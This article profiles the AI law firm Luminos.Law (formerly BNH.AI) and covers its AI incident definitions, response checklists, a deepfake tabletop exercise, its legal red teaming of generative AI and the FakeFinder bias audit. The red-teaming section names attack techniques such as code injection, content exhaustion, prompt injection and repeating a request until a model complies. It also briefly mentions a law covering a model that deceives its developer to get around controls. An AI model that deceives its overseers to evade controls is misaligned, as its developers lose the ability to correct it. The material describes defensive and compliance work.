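# Luminos.Law (formerly BNH.AI): AI red teaming and AI incident response

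## The firm and its definition of an AI incident

Luminos.Law, originally BNH.AI, was a law firm in Washington, D.C., that worked only on the legal risks of artificial intelligence and data analytics. Lawyers and data scientists jointly ran it. The firm advised companies on how to respond when an AI system causes harm and published free checklists for this. It later took up red teaming, which means trying to make a system produce harmful or prohibited results. It opened in early 2020 and operated for about five years, until ZwillGen, a larger firm specialising in technology and privacy law, acquired it.

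The founders were Andrew Burt, a lawyer, and Patrick Hall, a data scientist; "bnh" was short for "Burt and Hall". Burt had been a special adviser in the FBI's cyber division and was chief legal officer of Immuta, a data governance company that incubated the new firm, according to Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*. Hall worked for the software company H2O.ai. The firm was based in Washington, and Burt explained in VentureBeat's *bnh.ai is a new law firm focusing only on AI* that this was then the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could jointly run a law firm, so Hall could be a partner under local Rule 5.4(b). The firm officially launched on 19 March 2020. Burt told BigDATAwire, for *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020), that AI liabilities fell into three groups (fairness, privacy and security) and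 that companies would face fines, lawsuits and lost reputation because of them.

ZwillGen's copy of Burt's post *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024) shows that the firm was using the name Luminos.Law by January 2024. That spring, Burt took a team from the firm to start Luminos.AI, which sells software for managing AI risk. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Luminos.AI had to be a separate company because law firms cannot accept outside capital. ZwillGen's purchase of the law firm closed on 31 December 2024 and did not include Luminos.AI, according to Andrews's *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*. ZwillGen (2025) announced the deal on 8 January and put Luminos.Law's managing partner, Brenda Leong, in charge of a new AI Division. ZwillGen's lawyers write legal risk assessments for the Luminos.AI platform, as Burt (2025) described in *Announcing the ZwillGen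 Law Library*, and a ZwillGen affiliate has invested in Luminos.AI.

### Why AI needed its own kind of incident response

Burt and Hall explained the thinking behind the firm in *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an article for the technical publisher O'Reilly. They wrote it in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when past data had suddenly become a poor guide to how people would shop, travel or repay loans. They counted at least 1,200 reports of AI incidents in public and research databases. Companies had long kept incident response plans for computer break-ins, which set out in advance who detects the problem, limits the damage, makes repairs and draws the lessons. Burt and Hall saw no clear equivalent for AI. They gave three reasons why the existing plans were inadequate, each based on a property that they said other large software systems share to a lesser degree.

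AI models decay, or become less accurate, as the world moves away from the patterns in their training data, even if engineers maintain the code perfectly. The probability of an incident therefore often rises with time. Models that keep learning from new data are meant to avoid this, but Burt and Hall thought they could be even riskier, and pointed to Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it.

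AI systems are also more complex than most software, so investigators may be unable to establish what went wrong. Their output is probabilistic too. A wrong result from an ordinary program is usually a bug that a programmer can find and fix, but a predictive model is sometimes wrong even when it works as its builders intended, and no patch will eliminate its errors.

Expected error, the last of these properties, matters most for what follows. Decay and complexity make incidents more frequent and harder to investigate, but a company could cope with both by enlarging its security team. Expected error is different because security plans are designed to detect something abnormal. Burt told Heires (2020), in an interview for *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry*, that plans for cyber incidents may cover outside attacks on an AI system but were not designed for problems caused by the system's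 own properties.

### Failures and attacks

Burt and Hall defined an AI incident as "any behavior by the model with the potential to cause harm", whether or not anyone expected it. They divided incidents into attacks, in which an adversary manipulates the model or steals data encoded in it, for example, and failures, which involve no adversary and may come from accidents, negligence or unforeseeable outside circumstances.

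Computer security defines an incident differently. Burt and Hall recommended the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a starting point for planning. It defines an incident as a breach, or an imminent threat of a breach, of an organisation's security policies or of standard security practice. In April 2025 NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), and all seven examples illustrating the new document's definition involve an attacker. An incident usually involves an attacker, but it doesn't have to. The older guide also counted a user who exposes sensitive information through file sharing. Still, someone must have broken a rule or endangered a protected system. When a diagnostic model misses a cancer, there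 is no intruder and the hospital's data is intact, so a security team following either NIST document would not treat the error as an incident.

AI incidents also differ from ordinary security incidents in who is harmed. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that ordinary security reporting assumes a malicious outsider and treats the system's operator as the injured party, whereas reports of AI harm usually concern failures of the model. The people hurt by these failures are often patients, borrowers or job applicants, who may have a claim against the operator. A law firm therefore has good reason to want a definition that covers harm to them.

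An incident can be both an attack and a failure. Twitter users fed Tay racist and sexual messages until it repeated them, and Microsoft shut it down sixteen hours after release. *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, a later book chapter that Hall co-wrote, describes this as an attack on the training data that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, which the chapter otherwise lists among failures. The chapter keeps the broad definition of an incident and adds a third class, abuses, in which people use AI for their own harmful ends.

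### Preparedness and materiality

This definition is too broad to help much in deciding what to do on a given day. To guide those decisions, Burt and Hall proposed two measures of how serious an incident is.

Preparedness is the extent to which the organisation foresaw the harm and reduced it in advance. The organisation might let people appeal decisions, let operators flag odd behaviour, monitor the model continuously or keep a backup process. An organisation that has taken such steps may need only a small response. One that is caught off guard must work out what happened and whom it affected before it can start to recover.

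Materiality comes from model risk management, the practice by which banks inventory, document, test and monitor their models. It is a product:

materiality = impact of a model error × probability of that error

Sensitive data, threats to health or safety, harm to third parties, legal liability and damage to reputation all push it up.

Their example was a model that looks for malignant tumours in medical images. They gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans a year, 100 of which show cancer, and the model misses 10 of those. The probability of a miss on any one scan is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. If an undetected cancer has an impact of 100 points and the hospital relies on the model alone, materiality is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points per scan.

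Now suppose a radiologist re-reads every scan the model has cleared and finds 8 of the 10 missed cancers after a short delay. Each of those 8 errors now counts for 5 points instead of 100. The model hasn't improved, so the probability of an error is still 0.001. But the average error now counts for (2 × 100 + 8 × 5) ÷ 10 = 24 points, so materiality falls to 0.024, about a quarter of what it was.

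| Arrangement (invented figures) | Cancers the model misses | Misses the radiologist finds | Average impact of a miss | Materiality per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | none | 100 | 0.1 |
| Radiologist who finds most misses | 10 | 8 | 24 | 0.024 |
| Radiologist who finds few misses | 10 | 3 | 71.5 | 0.0715 |

The last row shows how much depends on whether the human and the model make different mistakes. Burt and Hall took their example from research on a tumour model that performed well overall but consistently missed a rare, aggressive cancer. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) explains that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct diseases, so a good average can hide performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. If all ten of the hospital's misses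 are of one rare type, and radiologists also find that type hard to see, the second reading removes less than a third of the materiality. A hospital that knew only each reader's average accuracy could not tell which row applied to it.

The two measures also overlap. The article treats the radiologist as both a form of preparation and a reason for lower materiality, so an organisation that scored the two separately would count the same safeguard twice. Hall's later chapter combines them using the Hand rule, a test from American negligence law that weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss it would prevent. On that account, an incident is more severe when the loss is greater and less severe when the operator took more care to limit it. This is a good guide to legal exposure but a less natural measure of harm, because a missed cancer harms the patient just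 as much however careful the hospital was.

### The case for involving lawyers early

Burt and Hall wrote that it is never too early to bring lawyers and compliance staff into an AI project. They sold that service, but most of the reasons they gave were existing laws that a reader could look up.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, considers whether a company's security was reasonable when it assigns blame after a breach or an attack, and a company that falls short can owe hundreds of millions of dollars. The FTC had just published guidance on AI, which Burt and Hall read as a hint of enforcement to come. State and federal breach-reporting laws, which cover some AI incidents, require companies to notify regulators or consumers of certain privacy and security problems or face heavy fines. In the hospital, the theft of patients' scans through the model could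 well have to be reported, while a run of missed tumours would more likely lead to lawsuits. An insurer may also refuse to pay if an organisation does not know which laws apply. Burt and Hall expected the legal burden to grow, and cited the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in both chambers of Congress in 2019.

Because of these laws, a company should call lawyers before anything goes wrong. A standard of reasonable security concerns the precautions a company had in place at the time, not those it added afterwards. Burt and Hall also cited legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's communications with a client from an opponent.

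Burt told Vanian (2021), in *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*, that the gap between lawyers and data scientists was "really, really wide", and that each side found the other's jargon intimidating. Engineers who know how a model works often do not know where it creates liability. The firm's partnership of lawyers and data scientists was an attempt to close that gap.

### Whether the definition is too broad

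If any behaviour that could cause harm is an incident, then so is every wrong prediction of any consequence. The hospital's model would produce ten incidents a year from missed cancers alone, and more from false alarms that send healthy people for biopsies. A definition that covers a system's routine operation no longer separates out the occasions that need attention.

Burt and Hall accepted that, under their definition, an unmonitored AI system practically guarantees incidents, but they denied that this made the definition useless. They argued that no security effort can prevent every incident, so organisations should expect many and let preparedness and materiality decide how much to do about each. The definition only ensures that someone looks at each incident, and the incident's severity limits the response.

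Other bodies put the filter in the definition itself. Nelson and colleagues distinguish events, which are any observable occurrences, from adverse events, which have a negative consequence, and reserve "incident" for an even narrower group. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). An event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". In Burt and Hall's usage, all ten cancers are incidents. Under the OECD's definitions, the two that nobody found would be incidents and the eight that the radiologist caught would be hazards, at least if the delay did no damage.

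Their choice has clear advantages for a company's internal purposes. The eight caught cancers are evidence of the same defect that let two through, and a hospital that recorded only the two would learn about it more slowly. The EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms are a partial precedent for sorting incidents by severity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how these rules set numerical materiality thresholds for incidents.

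The reply is weaker where "incident" is a legal term. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" must be reported to the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. A legislature could hardly set such a deadline for every behaviour that might hurt someone, and the Act requires that harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, includes one narrow case that does not require harm, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk.

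Burt and Hall also did not address how to count incidents. Each missed tumour may look like the ordinary error expected of a statistical model and need not prompt a response, even though the errors together may show that the model misses a whole type of cancer. The EU's financial rules deal with this by adding up related incidents that share a root cause. Sidhu and colleagues still list whether repeated failures are one incident or many as an open problem for AI. Severity can limit the response only if someone has decided beforehand what to measure it on and who measures it. The firm tried to settle such matters in advance with its checklists.

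## The AI incident response checklists

By July 2020 BNH.AI had put a free sample incident response plan on GitHub. It opens with a page of legal questions, followed by a checklist for each of six phases: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Anyone may copy and adapt the checklists for non-commercial purposes. Burt told Heires that the plan could serve as a template for industry-specific versions.

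### Why the firm combined two older methods

The six phases come from computer security, where the training organisation SANS teaches the same sequence. Much of the rest of the checklists comes from model risk management. Hall and Burt explained the combination in *Build Your AI Incident Response Plan*, an article for Cyber Defense Magazine. Model risk management helps prevent failures, in part because people from technology, compliance and audit question the models (banks call this "effective challenge"). Conventional incident response provides a framework for handling attacks.

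Hall and Burt thought neither model risk management nor security guidance was enough. Model risk management does not specifically address security or incident response, and it takes more people, time and technology than many small companies have. Security guidance is a poor fit for attackers who never break in or steal files. Their attack may look like heavy use of a prediction service. An insider may tamper with the training data, or a third party's AI software may contain malicious code. Combining the two methods would still leave out newer risks and the growing body of AI regulation, so the firm's plan covered those as well.

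The article also recommended incident response as a good use of limited resources for small companies that cannot manage full model risk management. The checklists only partly support this. The preparation list alone calls for an inventory of models, standard documentation and monitoring, which make up a large part of model risk management. A company that skipped these steps would have little information or tooling to use in responding to an incident.

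### Liability triage and preparation

*Getting Started* (2020), which the firm subtitled "Liability Triage", puts legal questions first. The organisation asks whether the event counts as an incident under its own policies, then what deadlines apply for containing the problem and notifying people inside and outside the organisation. Next, it checks whether employees and contractors followed reasonable security and safety standards, and whether they used data and models in line with privacy policies, warranties and users' reasonable expectations. It also checks whether any third parties kept to its standards, and whether the incident involved sensitive data. The firm counted credit, housing and employment decisions as sensitive, along with health records.

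The lists contain no worked example, but we can apply them to the hospital from the previous section. Suppose its radiologists notice that the tumour model keeps missing one rare, aggressive cancer. The incident involves health data. If a vendor built the model, the hospital needs to know what the vendor promised and whether it tested the model on rare cancers. Most of the triage concerns how the organisation behaved before the incident, which matters a great deal in a negligence case. None of it covers how many patients the model failed or what they need now.

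*Phase I* (2020), the preparation list, is meant to give the organisation good answers to such questions. The organisation writes a plan that defines an incident, ranks severity and assigns roles. It also sets up monitoring, a way to appeal the model's decisions, a way for operators to override them, and a "kill switch" that turns the model off. In the hospital, a patient's doctor could ask for a second reading and a radiologist could overrule the model.

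So that responders would be willing to use a kill switch, the firm wanted them to have confirmed authority over all the organisation's IT systems, and wanted each model's documentation to estimate how disconnecting it would affect the business. The documentation also records the model's normal behaviour, the rules that apply to it and any lawsuits the organisation anticipates. Recording anticipated lawsuits carries a risk, since the firm's containment list includes "previously generated documentation" as a possible source of liability.

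### Identifying the incident

In *Phase II* (2020), the organisation first works out what happened and how material it is. Most of the tests come from statistics. Residual analysis shows where the model's errors fall, so the hospital could use it to check whether the misses cluster in one type of cancer. Drift tests would show whether a new scanner was producing images unlike those in the training data. Disparate impact analysis compares outcomes between groups of patients. Other tests are aimed at attackers. One checks whether particular training data makes the model worse, which can expose poisoned data. In another, the organisation runs insiders' records through the model to check whether one of them has rigged it.

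The organisation then classes the incident as a failure or an attack, because the later steps differ. The firm listed 14 kinds of attack and 13 kinds of failure. The failures include feedback loops, unintended uses of a model, and silenced monitoring alerts. Plain inaccuracy is not among them, which is odd for a firm that made expected error central to its definition of an incident. A model that was never good at recognising a rare cancer, for example, fits none of the 13 well. "Data drift" would apply if the scans had changed, and "discrimination" if the missed patients came mostly from one group.

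Failures also seem to be far more common than attacks. In 2021 the firm worked with IQT, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, on an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), 95% of them involved no attacker. The true share of attacks may be higher, since public reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet.

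### Containing it

The first step in *Phase III* (2020) is to follow the approach the organisation has already chosen, either "Watch and Learn" or "Disrupt and Disconnect". Security teams face this choice with intruders, whom they can either leave in place for a while to study their methods or cut off at once, losing the chance to learn more. As part of its preparation, the organisation agrees on a standard approach and on how to depart from it.

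The choice is different when there is no adversary. If the hospital only watched its model, more patients would go undiagnosed. It could instead stop the harm and still collect evidence by having radiologists read every scan unaided while the model kept running in the background, with its results recorded but not used.

Next, the organisation finds out how far the problem extends. For an attack, it replays old network traffic and checks whether anyone has altered the code. For a failure, it checks whether the model is affecting other systems, reads users' comments and compares performance across different kinds of input. It also looks at cases near the model's decision threshold. If many of the missed cancers scored just below the threshold for raising an alarm, the hospital might catch them by lowering it, but it would also get more false alarms.

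The list is weaker on the harm itself. The organisation records what it lost, such as training data, source code or identities, and rates the impact under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard headings of computer security. One category of loss, "model outcomes", covers decisions such as loans and promotions. But a missed tumour may not fall under any of the three headings, so a hospital could complete the impact section without recording the harm to patients.

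The legal assessment is more thorough. Under fairness, the organisation looks for discrimination, unrepresentative data and insufficient testing or monitoring. Security covers safety standards, breach reporting and the protection of data and models. Privacy includes whether the organisation had a legal basis for collecting the data, whether it kept it too long and whether it can explain the model's decisions. A fourth group covers contracts, warranties and deceptive practices. The hospital's main legal risks would probably be insufficient testing on rare cancers and any claims it had made about the model's accuracy.

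The organisation then considers whether to notify law enforcement, federal and state regulators, and the public. The federal regulators listed include the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices and would be the obvious one for the hospital to notify.

The order of these steps is a problem because the instruction to shut down or replace a failing model comes only in the eradication list, after the legal assessment and the notices. A hospital that followed the lists in order could still be using the model to read scans while it wrote to regulators, unless it had chosen to disconnect the model at the outset.

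Burt later put much more weight on early containment. According to Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*, an article based on a 2024 podcast conversation with him, his reason is that diagnosing and fixing a fault in an AI system can take weeks or even months. An organisation therefore needs short-term options ready in advance, such as changing the model's behaviour, going back to an earlier version or disabling some functions. Brennen likewise recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment.

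### Eradication, recovery and lessons learned

*Phase IV* (2020) begins with preserving evidence. The organisation copies the memory of affected systems, including data the model has not yet processed, and seizes or copies the hard drives. It keeps the training data and all the software used to prepare data and run the model. It also computes hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal any later change to a file, and documents the chain of custody, a record of who held each item and when. The hospital would need this record if a patient sued and disputed which version of the model had read the scan.

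For an attack, the organisation then closes the attacker's routes in and out, limits how fast anyone can query the model, and rejects suspicious inputs such as duplicates or impossible combinations of values. For a failure, it shuts the model down. If it can't do without the model, it uses a temporary replacement, which may be business rules, human staff, a trusted benchmark model or a previously used model.

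The firm wanted organisations to check whether the replacement has the problem that caused the incident, as well as test its general accuracy. This is sensible for the hospital because an older model may have learned from the same scans. If those contained few examples of the rare cancer, the older model could miss it too. Radiologists are the safer choice if they can recognise that cancer and the hospital has enough of them.

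The recovery steps here come not from the firm's 2020 recovery checklist but from a later IAPP article, *AI incident response plans*, which refers readers to a Luminos.Law guide. The organisation hardens the revised or replacement model, then measures and documents its performance before returning it to full use. The hospital should measure performance separately for each type of cancer, because a good overall score hid the original fault. The article also improves on the 2020 containment list by having organisations address the immediate damage first, then pause operations and bring in temporary alternatives. For the hospital, addressing the damage would mean recalling patients whose scans the model had cleared.

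In *Phase VI* (2020), the organisation catalogues what it has learned and compares its earlier legal analysis with what happened. It considers whether the teams building its models need more varied experience or more knowledge of the subject, and whether to pay outsiders to find flaws or to expand its red teaming. Finally, it updates the plan and rehearses it in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which people act out their roles in an imagined incident.

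### The deepfake exercise

The firm helped IQT design one such exercise, *Deepfake Incident Response*, while it was still called BNH.AI. In the exercise, a US intelligence agency has used an AI tool called FakeFinder to judge whether a politically explosive video is real. The tool in the story is fictional, but its flaws come from an audit that IQT carried out in 2021. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in September 2023 at the National Defense University, which trains senior US officers and officials.

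Participants spent more than 90 minutes acting as the agency's AI incident response team. The seven roles were data scientist, senior analyst, legal and privacy, communications, information security, foreign liaison officer and deputy director. A moderator gave them a report alleging that FakeFinder performed poorly and then introduced a series of complications, including an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

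Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer, played the senior analyst. She distrusted the tool and tried to get human analysts more time to check the video. She also wanted any mistake blamed on the tool rather than her analysts, which put her in conflict with the data scientist. Commander Hermie Mendoza, who played the deputy director, thought assigning blame would distract the team, and emphasized openness and finding a way forward. The group decided it could not wait and passed the intelligence on. It turned out to be wrong, and the president's senior adviser sharply rebuked it.

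The checklists are hard to apply to this case because the team would still have had to judge the video with FakeFinder turned off, and human analysts, the natural replacement, needed more time than the team had. The remaining option was to say clearly how little confidence the result deserved, and the participants argued over how to do that.

Brennan and colleagues concluded that organisations cannot treat poor performance as a bug to patch, because retraining will not remove every limitation and because past errors affect whether people trust the tool. Their evidence is the experience of one class, as described by the exercise's designer, a faculty member and two participants. They did not measure whether anyone handled a later incident better.

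### Who used the checklists

Hall and Burt mentioned writing incident response plans for customers but did not name any. There is little public evidence that other organisations have used the checklists. Brennan and colleagues did not mention the checklists in their account of the exercise. IQT published its own guidebook on AI incident response in 2024. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon listed it among existing resources in *AI Incident Management* (2026). In slides on the guidebook, Brennen credited BNH.AI with work on the 2021 incident analysis but not on the guidebook itself.

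Like the firm's checklists, the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, has phases for preparation and containment, chain-of-custody records and annual tabletop exercises. The similar wording is not good evidence that the checklists influenced the plan. The plan credits NIST and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Since the firm also drew on conventional security guidance, a common source could explain the resemblance.

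### What generative models and agents change

The 2020 lists suit a model like the hospital's, which takes in a scan and returns a score. Generative models produce text or images, and agents also act through other software. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) with these newer systems in mind. The framework keeps much of the older approach, including model inventories, monitoring for drift, human review and a return to an earlier model. The main differences are in what to record and what to switch off.

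| | BNH.AI checklists (2020) | Coalition for Secure AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Training data, software, system logs, network traffic | Also prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and tool calls |
| Containment | Isolate, shut down or replace the model | Also disable an agent's tools, tighten its permissions or reset a model's memory |
| Attacks | Poisoning, model theft, evasion and others | Also prompt injection, in which text given to a model manipulates its behaviour |

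Suppose the hospital replaces its tumour model with an agent that reads scans, writes reports and books biopsies. The agent may write two different reports from the same scan and instructions, so saving the model and its software, as the 2020 lists require, would not be enough to recreate a report that misled a doctor. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises organisations to preserve the raw output along with the prompts and settings that produced it. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the hospital will also have no hard drive to seize and will depend on the records it arranged to keep.

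The kill switch also becomes harder to use. If the hospital stops the agent halfway through its work, some patients may have a report but no appointment, and the biopsies it has already booked will still go ahead. The hospital could instead withdraw the agent's permission to make bookings while letting it continue to read scans under supervision. In an abstract for the May 2026 workshop, published in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued more generally that containment has to work on an agent's permissions rather than on sections of a network. The 2020 lists don't cover such permissions.

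None of this requires a completely new method. Lambros, much as Hall and Burt had, rejected both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that organisations must start again. In the same collection, Robert Saul, who leads a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described the work as the usual planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Saul (2026) reported in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that the teams that respond fastest had prepared better but did not have more tools or people. That supports the firm's emphasis on preparation, although it rests on his team's experience and not on a controlled comparison.

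The 2020 lists still have an advantage on legal questions. In the coalition's sample division of duties, lawyers are accountable for external communications and consulted before a model goes offline, but are only kept informed about the technical investigation. BNH.AI's lists involve lawyers from the first page. Their distinction between failures and attacks also remains useful. Raunak and Cihon made a similar distinction when they proposed separate NIST workstreams for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction.

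Finding the cause may be the hardest step to apply to generative systems. In their O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall argued that an organisation must understand how its model works to contain or correct errors, and they recommended interpretable models. With generative systems, that understanding may never be complete. Microsoft warns in its guidance that harmful behaviour can arise from a combination of training data, later adjustments, the user's context and retrieved information, so investigators may narrow down the causes without isolating a single defect. The replacement that the firm described as temporary might then have to stay in place for months, and the hospital would need enough radiologists to read every scan in the meantime.

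## Red teaming for legal, safety and reputational harm

The cause of a harmful AI output may take months to find, so a company has a strong reason to discover the output before its users do. By January 2024 the firm was red teaming generative AI systems for this purpose. The practice came from the military and computer security, where a team plays the attacker. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, saw significant open questions about what the term meant for AI and what red teaming could do for regulation. The firm started from the law and had lawyers and data scientists plan the tests together.

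### The method

*How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (Burt, 2024) set out the method in Harvard Business Review. The first step was to give riskier systems more testing and, often, outside testers. The hospital from the earlier sections might let its own staff check a tool that summarises meetings, but a chatbot that discusses scan results with patients would justify an outside team.

The firm then analysed the client's legal exposure and turned the analysis into a list of "degradation objectives". These are the harms a red team is told to look for, ranked by the damage or liability they could cause. *Red teaming for Gen AI harms*, by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also puts setting objectives at the start of a typical exercise, but the firm was distinctive in basing them on legal analysis.

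The firm ranked the harms because a generative system accepts almost any input and its output varies, so nobody can test for everything. The firm also wanted objectives precise enough for a tester to attempt, such as "the chatbot reveals one patient's results to another" rather than "privacy". Lawyers, data scientists, project managers, procurement staff and the business units using the system contributed to the list.

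Testers then attacked the system by hand and with automated tools. Burt's examples of techniques include code injection, which puts computer code in the input, and content exhaustion, which overwhelms the model with material. Testers can follow up on suspicious answers by hand and use automated tools to repeat a request thousands of times, which is useful because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

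Finally, the team documented its results in a standard form and reported them to the engineers. In ZwillGen's copy of his post on the article, Burt explained that without consistent records, the red team struggles to understand its own findings, and the engineers struggle even more. The firm offered to do the work under legal privilege.

### The harms the firm looked for

*A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (June 2024) has the fullest public list of objectives. It now carries ZwillGen's name, but it dates from six months before the acquisition, and the work it attributes to "we" includes the firm's earlier work with IQT.

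For copyright and personal data, the guide treats a model's output and its training data as separate risks. A model may reproduce part of an article or a competitor's marketing images, and the law had not settled how much similarity is too much. Fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying, might not cover training on protected works, and would not necessarily help against trademark or patent claims. If a company has decided to exclude a dataset from training, the red team can test whether it was actually excluded.

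The guide cites a real case of each kind of privacy risk. A popular South Korean chatbot closed after it exposed personal information in conversations. The description fits Lee Luda, which its developer suspended in January 2021. In the same year, the FTC made a company, apparently the photo storage company Everalbum, give up a model it had trained on personal data without consent. This remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, is harsh because the company loses the model as well as the data.

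Two other objectives concern gaps between a company's statements and its system's behaviour. Many chatbots say they cannot access the user's location, yet some can still give directions to the nearest McDonald's. That may breach a privacy policy or a contract, as well as data protection law. A company may also deceive customers by overselling what its model can do or failing to make clear that they are talking to a machine, which falls under the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. The red team collects the company's policies, marketing and on-screen text, and checks each statement against the model's behaviour.

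Bias can create liability in so many ways that the firm did not try to list them. It advised each company to choose the fairness problems most relevant to its own model. For example, training data may underrepresent women, which the guide describes as common in healthcare, or portray a group in a prejudiced way.

### Harms the law does not reach

Ranking harms by liability can put serious harms too low on the list, because a company's liability depends on how bad the harm is, whether the law recognises it and whether the injured person can prove it. Suppose the hospital's chatbot is so reassuring that some worried patients never book an appointment. Few of them would learn what had happened, and fewer could prove it in court, so a lawyer might reasonably rank this harm below the chatbot copying a page from a medical textbook.

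*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red teaming events to examine whose interests these tests protect and who decides what counts as bad behaviour by a model. Under the firm's method, the client and its lawyers largely decide. The ranking includes harm to the client's customers even without a lawsuit, but includes harm to anyone else, such as a person whose details appear in an answer, only if it could create liability or hurt the business.

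The firm partly addressed this with a final category, "other harms", which covered damage to reputation and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It noted that troubling results with no direct link to a law had still drawn attention from agencies such as the FTC, making penalties more likely. The category adds to the list of harms, but the concern is still the company's exposure, so a harm that stays hidden, like the missed appointments, would remain near the bottom.

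The guide has no objective for physical injury, a more surprising gap because the law clearly covers it. A wrong drug dose from the hospital's chatbot would be classed only as a hallucination. The firm presented the list as its most common objectives rather than a complete set, and a hospital's lawyers would presumably add patient safety at the top. But a company that copied the list without doing its own analysis could miss its worst risk.

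### The FakeFinder audit

The firm's most detailed public results predate ChatGPT. Between July and September 2021, IQT Labs audited FakeFinder, the deepfake detector that later inspired the tabletop exercise. IQT Labs staff had built the tool from six models that had done well in public competitions. In *AI Assurance*, a series of posts on the audit, Brennen and Ashley reported security holes and a serious limitation: the models had learned to detect only face swaps, and the documentation didn't warn users of this.

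The firm handled the bias testing. It examined two of the six models, Selimsef and NTech, using videos from the preview dataset of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. The videos had no information about race or sex, so the audit team labelled a small subset by eye as East Asian, Black, South Asian or white, and as female or male. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body, so the right label was unclear. The firm therefore tested Selimsef on both faces and bodies, found similar results, and tested NTech on faces only.

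Its main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which US lawyers use in discrimination cases:

adverse impact ratio = rate of favourable outcomes in one group ÷ rate in the comparison group

If a bank approves 35 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the ratio of their approval rates is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The firm accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 and considered 0.9 to 1.11 ideal. For FakeFinder, the firm counted "fake" verdicts instead of approvals. Whether that verdict is favourable depends on the video, since it protects someone whose face a forger has used but discredits someone whose video is real.

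The firm also compared error rates between groups. Hall and Burt gave the following results in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, a presentation for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. These results match those IQT Labs reported for NTech.

| Groups compared | Adverse impact ratio | Ratio of false alarms | Ratio of missed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to white | 1.004 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
| Black to white | 0.821 | 0 | 3.488 |
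| South Asian to white | 0.694 | 0 | 0 |
| Female to male | 1.035 | undefined (no false alarms for men) | 2.276 |

Only the South Asian group fails the four-fifths rule, as it did with Selimsef. The last two columns show that the model missed no South Asian fakes and raised no false alarms about South Asian faces. This contradicts Hall and Burt's interpretation of the 0.694 ratio, which was that the tool would detect 694 South Asian deepfakes for every 1,000 white ones.

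The ratio is also low because it counts "fake" verdicts among all of a group's videos, including the real ones, so it falls when a group has fewer fakes. Suppose 75 of 100 white videos and 50 of 100 South Asian videos are fake. A perfect detector would produce a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67 and fail the test. If the published figures all describe the same videos, fakes were only about two-thirds as common among the South Asian videos as the white ones. Brennen and Ashley suspected that the sample had too few South Asian examples.

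The Black group shows the opposite problem. Its ratio of 0.821 passes, yet the model missed fakes with Black faces about three and a half times as often as fakes with white faces. The published ratios imply miss rates of roughly 7% for Black faces and 2% for white faces. They also imply false alarm rates of about 3% for East Asian faces and 0.5% for white faces. That relative difference is large, but in a small sample a handful of videos could account for it.

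The adverse impact ratio had the best legal support of the tests in this audit, but it was also the most likely to mislead. It suits decisions about loans and jobs, where approval benefits whoever gets it, but a detector's correct answer depends on the video. The error rates were more informative, though Brennen and Ashley noted that regulators and courts had barely considered such measures.

The sample has other limits. The labels recorded how people looked to the audit team, which may differ from how they would describe themselves, and the firm did not test combinations such as Black women. The NTech results that IQT Labs published in full came from videos used to train the model. On new videos, the average scores for videos that were actually fake differed by 10.67% between white and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women, much more than on the training videos. The audit gave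 IQT Labs good reason to test the other four models, as the firm recommended, but the sample was too small and uneven to measure the bias precisely.

### The RoBERTa audit

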